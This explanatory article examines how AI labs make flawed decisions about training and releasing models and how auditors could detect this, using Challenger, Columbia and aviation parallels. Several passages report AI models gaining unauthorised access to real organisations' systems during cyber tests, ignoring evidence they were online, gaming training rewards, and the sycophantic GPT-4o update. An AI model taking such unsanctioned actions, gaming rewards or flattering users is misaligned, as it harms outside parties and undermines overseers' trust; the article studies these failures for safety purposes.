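# Organisational decision-making failures in AI labs and how they are audited

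## Who decides in an AI lab, and what counts as a decision failure

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in these companies decide which models to train, how to test them, whether staff may use them in their own work and when to release them. These decisions can go wrong because of faults in the organisation rather than the model. The study of organisational decision failures in AI labs covers how this happens and how auditors inside or outside the company could find the fault before it does harm.

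Decision failures in AI labs matter only if the labs' decisions affect the risk of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that this risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. One of his examples is whether developers are willing, or legally bound, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

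### The decisions and the people who make them

Most of the large labs have published safety frameworks that set out how they will make these choices. A safety framework ties dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. For instance, it might require certain protections before the public can use a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contain some provision for accountability, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large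 developers to write, publish and follow one.

OpenAI has two overlapping governance documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the Preparedness Framework's two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

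Four parties deal with a model that approaches one of these levels. Safety staff test it and interpret the results. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Leadership can therefore overrule the advisory group without breaking the framework. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish press report on a reorganisation in July 2026, OpenAI's safety department now reports to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change by saying it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

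The most important decisions are whether to start or continue a training run, use a model internally, release it, change the safety framework, and disclose an incident.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to continue training. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Staff further down the company also have stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, internal use or a release. When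 automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. It involves no public launch, so outsiders may never learn that anyone made a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. However, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not require the group's involvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes a section to the company's comparable review before internal deployment.

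Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if its residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, exceeds an acceptable level. The severe harms considered include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

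A change to a lab's governance framework can matter more than any single release because it alters the rules for all later releases. At OpenAI, seven offices or groups, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel, may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department runs the process. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days.

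AI labs revise their safety policies, so anyone examining a past decision has to establish which version was in force at the time. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if it thought its models unsafe, except where it has a substantial lead over its rivals. METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development predates that change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth since February. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

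Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff assess an event's severity, investigate it and then determine whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The Frontier Governance Framework does not identify the officer who decides whether a report is required.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi identifies four parties at Anthropic that can veto big advances in capability: the chief executive, a second senior executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. He doubts that the policy binds Anthropic much, because the company can change the text at any time. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, version history).

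### Judging a decision by its process

A decision failure is a decision that people reach by a defective process, given what their organisation knew or could easily have learned at the time, regardless of the outcome. A lab that releases a model without testing its safeguards has committed a decision failure even if no attacker happens to try the obvious route. If a lab instead tests for months, consults outside experts and acts on their findings, a later attack that nobody had thought of does not make its decision to release a failure.

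A record of harmless releases is weak evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that each release carries a 5% chance of serious harm at a reckless lab and a 1% chance at a careful one. If the risks are independent, the reckless lab has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through ten releases without serious harm, and the careful lab has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). An observer who initially thought a lab equally likely to be careful or reckless should, after ten such releases, be only about 60% confident that it is careful. For disasters much rarer than this, the record would be even weaker evidence.

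"Cheaply" is the contestable word in the definition. Any lab could learn more by waiting another year, so the cost of finding out has to stand in some proportion to the possible harm. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy, published in October 2024, supplies two small cases:

- Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It broke a rule, but by its account the extra days produced better tests. That is hardly a decision failure.
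- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These techniques cost little, and a test without them can make a model look weaker than it is.

In the second case, Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. That judgement may well be right, but whether the process was sound depends on whether the people who relied on the test results knew about the gap. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal report on the model's capabilities, which counts in its favour.

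Two well-documented biases make this kind of assessment difficult. The first, hindsight bias, is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using accounts of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told groups of readers different endings and asked how likely each ending had been, given the facts. Readers gave the ending they had heard a higher probability than readers who had heard no ending gave it.

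Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the rater knows what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people thought worse of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient died than if the patient survived, although the facts and the odds before the operation were the same. Outcome bias can distort an auditor's verdict even when hindsight bias has not distorted their view of the evidence. Both biases also work in a lab's favour after a success, by making a thin safety case look like good judgement.

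An auditor therefore has to reconstruct what people knew when they made the decision. The auditor collects dated test results, drafts, messages and minutes, sets aside everything that came later, and asks which options the decision-makers considered and what one more test would have required. OpenAI's written justifications would be useful, especially the conditions they state under which the reasoning would fail, because an auditor can check whether anyone watched for those conditions. But people write these justifications to get a model approved, so messages from the same week may give a better idea of what the author believed.

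OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases illustrates the standard. The company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. If later tests found such a model harmless, the delay would look wasteful, but the decision would still have been reasonable on the evidence the company had.

Judging a decision by its process should include looking at what people did with the evidence, including whether they changed a plan because of it. Otherwise it rewards paperwork, because a lab can hold every meeting, file every form and still decide badly. An accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it does not show that the decision was a failure.

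Decision failures in AI labs take three main forms, and a single decision can involve all three. The first is underestimating a risk, where people settle on a lower figure than their own evidence supports. The second is resisting information about a risk, where people avoid gathering it or it gets lost between the person who has it and the person who decides. The third is a lack of accountability, where no identifiable person has both the duty to act on a risk and the power to do so.

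### What an audit examines

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against a stated standard. An internal audit team examines the company's controls and decisions and reports to the board, so that the managers under examination do not control the findings. In an external audit, an independent third party with access to non-public information conducts the examination. Either can provide assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that governance, risk management and controls work.

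Labs already undergo some audits. OpenAI, for example, has outside assessors check its information security against established standards. Those audits cover matters such as who can access the files that make up a model, but not whether the company was right to train or release it.

Evaluating a model, which means testing what it can do or tends to do, does not audit the lab's decisions about it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Frontier Governance Framework that its scalable evaluations measure proxies, and that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An evaluator might report that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems. An auditor of the decision would ask who saw that number, whether they knew how hard the testers had tried to get the model to succeed, who argued that the number was too high for release, and how the lab responded.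 A lab with excellent evaluations can still make poor decisions if the results arrive after it has fixed the launch date.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation's people treat risk in practice. It is harder to examine than documents or test scores. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy for reporting violations of its framework, which includes protection against retaliation and a new way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An auditor can quickly confirm that the policy exists, but needs much longer to find out whether a junior engineer would use it in the week before a launch.

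### Where the subject came from

This subject draws on accident research that is decades older than today's AI labs. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers, partly in reply, studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids that had avoided such accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations (HROs), meaning organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

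Dietterich (2018) applied this work to AI in a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that people and AI systems in high-risk uses must together form an HRO, following the five principles from the earlier studies, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot meet that standard. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales had used at 15 public events, producing 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with that if staff checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed.

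Dietterich was writing about organisations that use AI. Essays on internet forums in 2022 and 2023 applied the same question to the companies that build it. Several labs planned to develop increasingly powerful systems in steps and check each one before continuing. The essays' main concern was whether a lab would halt after a bad result, since the checks protect no one if it wouldn't. Halting leaves staff idle, and some may take their knowledge to a competitor.

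Also in 2023, Jonas Schuett argued that labs need an internal audit function. Fuller proposals for auditing labs followed in December 2025 and January 2026. The January proposal uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an external audit can support.

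## How labs come to underestimate risks

People can underestimate a risk without hiding anything or breaking any rule. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it yet.

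The process begins when something happens that the system's design did not allow for. The people who understand the system best investigate and find a reason to think the problem is tolerable. The organisation carries on, and nothing bad follows. When the problem returns, perhaps slightly worse, people compare it with the previous occurrence instead of the original design, so they come to tolerate larger departures from that design. With each repetition, they gain more experience that seems reassuring.

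### The Challenger launch

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected gas to damage the rings, but engineers found such damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, tested how much damage an O-ring could take and still seal. The ring could take more damage than it had suffered in flight, and a second ring served as a backup, so NASA kept flying. Damage recurred in 1984 and 1985, and on one flight gas got past the first ring and damaged the second. Managers then placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint the rings sealed, but waived it for flight after flight.

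The backup ring offered less protection than it seemed to. If each ring failed independently one time in 100 (an invented figure), both would fail together one time in 10,000. But cold stiffens rubber, so a cold morning made both rings in a joint more likely to fail at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes this as a common way to underestimate risk, in which people multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the result.

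Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's procedures. They had recorded the problem, reviewed it and formally accepted it. She rejected the popular story that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Schedule and budget pressure influenced what everyone regarded as normal work. She also considered structural secrecy important, meaning the unintended loss of risk information between specialised units and levels of the organisation.

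On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. They did not want to fly with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, which had produced the worst leak of gas past a ring. But a warm launch had also produced a leak, and the engineers could not calculate the temperature at which a joint would fail. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

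In a normal review, the contractor had to show that its booster was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that he and his colleagues had instead had to prove that it was unsafe. Vaughan's explanation was that NASA's managers demanded the same numerical rigour as always. That standard kept unproven equipment on the ground when the contractor was arguing for a launch. Because the engineers were now arguing against one, the same standard made missing data a reason to fly, and the burden of proof shifted without anyone announcing a change.

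### What a clean record shows

By that evening the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. How much reassurance should this have given anyone?

Suppose that every flight carries the same probability of disaster, *p*, and that the flights are independent. The probability of *n* flights without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability at 5% and solve for *p*:

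(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result, that 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate, is called the rule of three. For the shuttle's 24 flights, the bound was about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 flights without an accident, so the record did little to settle the disagreement. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and the crew died on two of them.

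A lab that has made 100 releases without an accident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3% per release. The true rate may be far lower. But if the rate were 1%, the lab would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making 100 releases without an accident. It would need about 30,000 accident-free releases to rule out rates above one in 10,000.

The bound also assumes that every release is equally risky, which is a poor assumption when each model is more capable than the last. If the releases have different risks, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability of a clean record is roughly exp(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)). A clean record then bounds the sum of the past risks at about 3, and their average at about 3/*n*. It doesn't bound the risk of the next release unless someone can show how that release resembles the earlier ones.

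Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an accident grows by a tenth with each release. At the same 5% standard, a hundred releases without an accident are then compatible with a risk of about 25% at the hundredth. If the risk doubles with each release, the figure is about 86%. An accident record made up mostly of weak models therefore provides little evidence about the risk of a strong one.

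Boeing made a similar error with its 737 MAX-8. As Kroll and colleagues recount, the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in the KC-46 military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

Uneventful use of a model can still be good evidence about the same model in similar use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That reasoning is sounder than using experience with one model to judge the next. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might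 change suddenly with scale.

A model's record can also look clean because nobody noticed its accidents. Two months before METR's review, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement concerned public use, so the discovery does not contradict it, but a count in March of incidents across all uses of the model would have missed this one.

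### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

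OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits another cause of underestimation in Kroll and colleagues' review, failing to consider how separately acceptable risks interact.

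Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT‑4o, the results of automated tests looked good, as did those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time, and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it.

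The company had favourable numbers, but its testers felt an unease they could not quantify. It launched anyway, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". Thiokol's engineers had faced the same difficulty in 1986. In both cases, the available measurements supported going ahead, so people with doubts had to produce measurements of their own.

OpenAI assumed, without checking, that users would dislike a model that was bad for them. This assumption is least likely to hold for sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy agreement. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same ratings to judge A/B tests, so good ratings in those tests were weaker evidence than they appeared.

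OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. More significantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch directly.

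### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden data from simulated networks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that had set up the test machines, knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

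Nobody checked the assumption that the machines were offline. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards used in its public releases, to measure their full ability. By its own account, this is safe only when the test environment properly contains the model. The effort of checking the connection beforehand would have been small compared with the possible harm, so running the tests without checking was a decision failure.

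From early April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had tightened the isolation of its own computing systems. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Running a powerful model in a test full of fictional companies had seemed low-risk.

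The company paused its cyber evaluations while it made changes:

- Outside testers should now isolate their machines from the internet by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
- Prompts should state what the model may and may not access, as an instruction instead of a description of the environment.
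- Automated monitoring should stop a run that goes outside its limits and alert a person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a related problem without any misconfiguration. It deliberately gave the Anthropic model Mythos 5 internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's first review had found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The conditions differed too much for a direct comparison, but a prediction for AISI's tests based on the lower rate would have badly underestimated the risk. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

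A separate decision about Mythos 5 comes closer to the pattern Vaughan described. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some tasks designed to teach it to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. It trained a second version without them, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on tests of whether the model behaved as intended. Staff noted that the drop was within the variation between past training runs and that the scores were comparable to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Employees also found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

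The staff had judged a warning sign by comparing it with what earlier models had done. A company that keeps doing this can miss the total decline when each model is only slightly worse than the last, but Anthropic's later measurements do not show one. After the incidents, it tested how readily its models explained away evidence that they should stop, scoring them from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, worse than Mythos Preview at about 2.4 but better than most of the older models, and the two newest models scored below 2. Anthropic did not have this test when it chose between the versions. It now thinks leaving out the training tasks was a mistake and says it will not accept this kind of compromise with more powerful models.

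### Ordinary error or normalisation?

Both companies corrected the faults and published detailed accounts, so these may simply have been engineering errors. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update to a good post-mortem on a service outage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner had built all the affected tests.

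Some lab accidents are ordinary errors. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay posted on a forum, describes a coding mistake at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a reward, so a model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The essay treats this as evidence of poor safety culture, but nobody in its account saw a warning and chose to accept it.

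An auditor should be able to distinguish an ordinary error from normalisation by looking at the history before the incident. After an ordinary error, the auditor should find no earlier warning, or one that staff promptly acted on. If the cause was normalisation, there should be a series of similar warnings, each with a written reason for accepting it, and the later reasons should cite the earlier acceptances.

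OpenAI is publicly known to have overruled its testers' warnings only once, in its April decision to launch an update to GPT‑4o. To judge whether this was normalisation, an auditor would need the testers' notes on earlier GPT‑4o updates. If they had voiced similar unease before, and OpenAI had launched without trouble, the April decision would look much more like normalisation. For now, it is better described as a single decision that gave too much weight to quantitative results.

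The open internet connection looks more like an ordinary error than normalisation, because nobody appears to have known about it and accepted it. How long it stayed open is harder to excuse. The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter because the first known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, the breach of Hugging Face. The incident that Anthropic found in August had gone unnoticed for about seven months. These delays show weak monitoring, but to show normalisation, someone would have to find an ignored alert or an ignored request for better checks.

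Automated monitors check the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models, looking for ones that reward cheating. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents. The reviewers' records would be especially useful to an auditor, since they should contain each warning and the reason for rejecting it.

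Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back. By September, further experiments had convinced Anthropic that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. It had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Ordinary error therefore explains the open connection but not everything that followed. Anthropic revised its account within six weeks, which counts against the idea that it was committed to explaining the incidents away.

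Changes in what a lab counts as acceptable can also help show whether it is underestimating risks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A threshold can change for good reasons, such as better evidence about what leads to harm. A change would be more worrying if staff made it only when a model came close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It would take several outside reviews, all finding that the lab's estimate was too low, to suggest a trend.

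Insiders can also tell auditors where to look. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in 2026, said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). His view is worth pursuing because he was close to the launch process, but it does not establish which explanation fits a particular incident.

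### Mistakes in the direction of caution

If labs' errors were unbiased, some should make them too careful. An auditor who examines only accidents will miss those errors, so a fair sample also has to include delays and restrictions.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, because it could not rule that out. OpenAI has used the same approach with its own capability levels. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. The freeze was probably not excessive, since staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also raised its published estimate of the risk of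 catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Amodei has cited Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of the Mythos model as examples of costly restraint. Thezvi accepts that they were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to act in several of Amodei's examples. A delay or restriction can therefore be weak evidence that a lab is cautious.

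Excessive caution can encourage normalisation, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss them and may dismiss a real one. Making the alarm less sensitive would reduce the workload but might cause it to miss a real event. Anthropic has chosen instead to tighten the rules for dismissing a warning and to make its monitors more precise.

A lab can also underestimate a risk when no one checks that its safeguards are working. The stricter protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 included filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that these filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, leaving 133 million conversations without them.

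## How information about risk is not gathered or not passed on

Bad news about a model changes a decision only if someone looks for it, notices it and reports it, and the person in charge listens and acts on it. The process can fail at any of these five steps. A lab can then underestimate a risk without anyone misreading the evidence, because it never reached the people who needed it.

If each of five steps works nine times in ten (an invented figure), independently of the others, bad news gets through only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A second, independent channel of the same quality, such as a direct route from engineers to the board, would raise this to 83%. The gain would be much smaller if both channels ran through the same manager.

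### Where teams lose a warning

In *Team errors* (1999), Kunihide Sasou and James Reason studied how teams in nuclear power, aviation and shipping fail to recover from mistakes. They distinguished between failing to detect a mistake, failing to indicate it to others and failing to correct it. Detecting covers the first two steps above, looking and noticing. Indicating means reporting the mistake, and correcting covers hearing the report and changing the plan.

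Johnson's *The Team-Based Operation of Safety-Critical Programmable Systems in US Commercial Aviation* describes an undetected steering error on a container ship. Investigators concluded that an officer had set the automatic steering to 257° instead of 237°. The ship had two radars, satellite positioning and three qualified deck officers besides the master. The night was clear, and the correct course was written on the chart in ink. Nobody compared the setting with the chart, and about 45 minutes later the ship ran aground at full speed.

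As Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 approached Burbank in March 2000, both pilots knew that the aircraft was not set up for a normal landing. The first officer did not mention it because he believed the captain was already correcting it. The plane overran the runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped in front of a petrol station. *Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011) also cites an analysis of 300 aviation incident reports, which found that when the captain was flying, the first officer tried to correct the error in only 30% of the incidents. The figure for all flights may well be higher, since an error that a first officer corrects early may never produce an incident report.

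People who stay silent about a possible mistake are often making a reasonable guess that it was intended. Johnson describes a ferry that left a Scottish port by an unusual route. The chief officer saw it turning too slowly, but nobody had told him the new plan, so he could not easily tell whether the slow turn was deliberate. He warned the master too late, and the ferry touched the bottom. A researcher who sees a strange result in another team's training run faces the same uncertainty.

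The Challenger launch was a failure to correct a danger that Thiokol's engineers had detected and reported to their managers. By contrast, Johnson describes an airliner's crew who refused a controller's instruction to turn towards high ground two miles away. The controller then asked whether they were at 3,500 feet, but they were at 2,500, the height he had assigned them. Johnson concludes that teams running dangerous equipment need a certain amount of distrust.

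### The requests for pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell from the film how badly the wing was damaged. The Defense Department could have tried to photograph the wing in orbit, and engineers made three separate requests for images.

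On 22 January, managers stopped the effort to get pictures, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked colleagues and found nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures, but she had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike. Rodney Rocha, one of that team's leaders, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that NASA discouraged engineers from writing to people far above them.

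The engineers had to demonstrate a danger before they could get the pictures that would show whether there was one. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge, and the shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing all seven crew members.

Much of this fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. Specialists hold different parts of the evidence, and each group passes a summary upwards. The people above them lack the time or training to read the original, and they summarise again. More information is lost in formal channels, because a request without the right sponsor can look unnecessary.

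One of the Columbia engineers' slides illustrates the effect. They had estimated the damage with a model based on tests with small pieces of foam. The slide had a heading that described the test data as conservative, but text below it, near the bottom, showed that the flight debris was 640 times the volume of the test piece (1,920 cubic inches compared with 3). People shortened the message at each level, and by the time a manager summarised the analysis for the mission management team, the uncertainty had been lost and the conclusion was that the strike did not threaten the flight.

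Teams misdirect information even without several layers of management. Bell and Kozlowski describe a study of 69 command-and-control teams whose members often shared inaccurate information or sent important information to the wrong teammate. They also suggest that errors are harder to catch when experts work separately and combine their results at the end. A lab makes a release decision in roughly this way, by combining separate tests of cybersecurity, biology and model behaviour. An auditor could trace one caveat from a test log through each later document to see where it disappears.

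OpenAI's board may also have lacked advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. Helen Toner, a director until the board crisis of November 2023, said in a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the directors beforehand and that they learned of the launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months.

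If staff saw it that way, they may have had no reason to think the board would want to know. Toner did not accept this innocent explanation, and cited the launch as one example of Sam Altman, the chief executive, withholding information. Messages from the weeks before the launch could help show which explanation is right. Either way, a rule that tells staff to report important launches will miss those they don't expect to be important.

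### When an organisation may prefer not to know

At a meeting on 21 January 2003, Ham said there was not much anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. If she had been right, pictures of the wing would have had no practical use. The accident board later asked NASA what it could have done, and NASA found that it might have sent the shuttle Atlantis to collect the crew, at considerable risk, if it had learned of the hole early enough. Nobody had searched for such a remedy during the flight because no damage had been confirmed, and one reason for not looking for damage was that there seemed to be no remedy.

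A test has decision value only if at least one possible result would change what people do. In a hypothetical case, a lab has finished a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing the model earns the lab $100 million if it is sound and costs the lab $200 million if it is flawed. If the lab knows about the flaw and repairs it before release, it makes a profit of $60 million. A test costs $2 million and always finds a flaw if there is one.

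| What the lab does | Expected result for the lab, in $ million |
|---|---|
| Releases without testing | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 |
| Tests, and repairs the model if it is flawed | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 94 |
| Tests, but releases whatever the result | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 2 = 68 |

The test is worth $24 million to a lab that will act on the result, but it wastes $2 million if the lab will not move its launch date.

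Now suppose that a bad result would be expensive for the lab, for example because its safety framework might require a long halt to training or because customers might sue over a flaw the lab had recorded in writing. Say the lab loses $250 million after a bad result instead of making $60 million. The expected result of testing falls to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 250 − 2 = $63 million. Releasing without a test is worth $70 million, so a lab that considered only its own finances would choose not to test.

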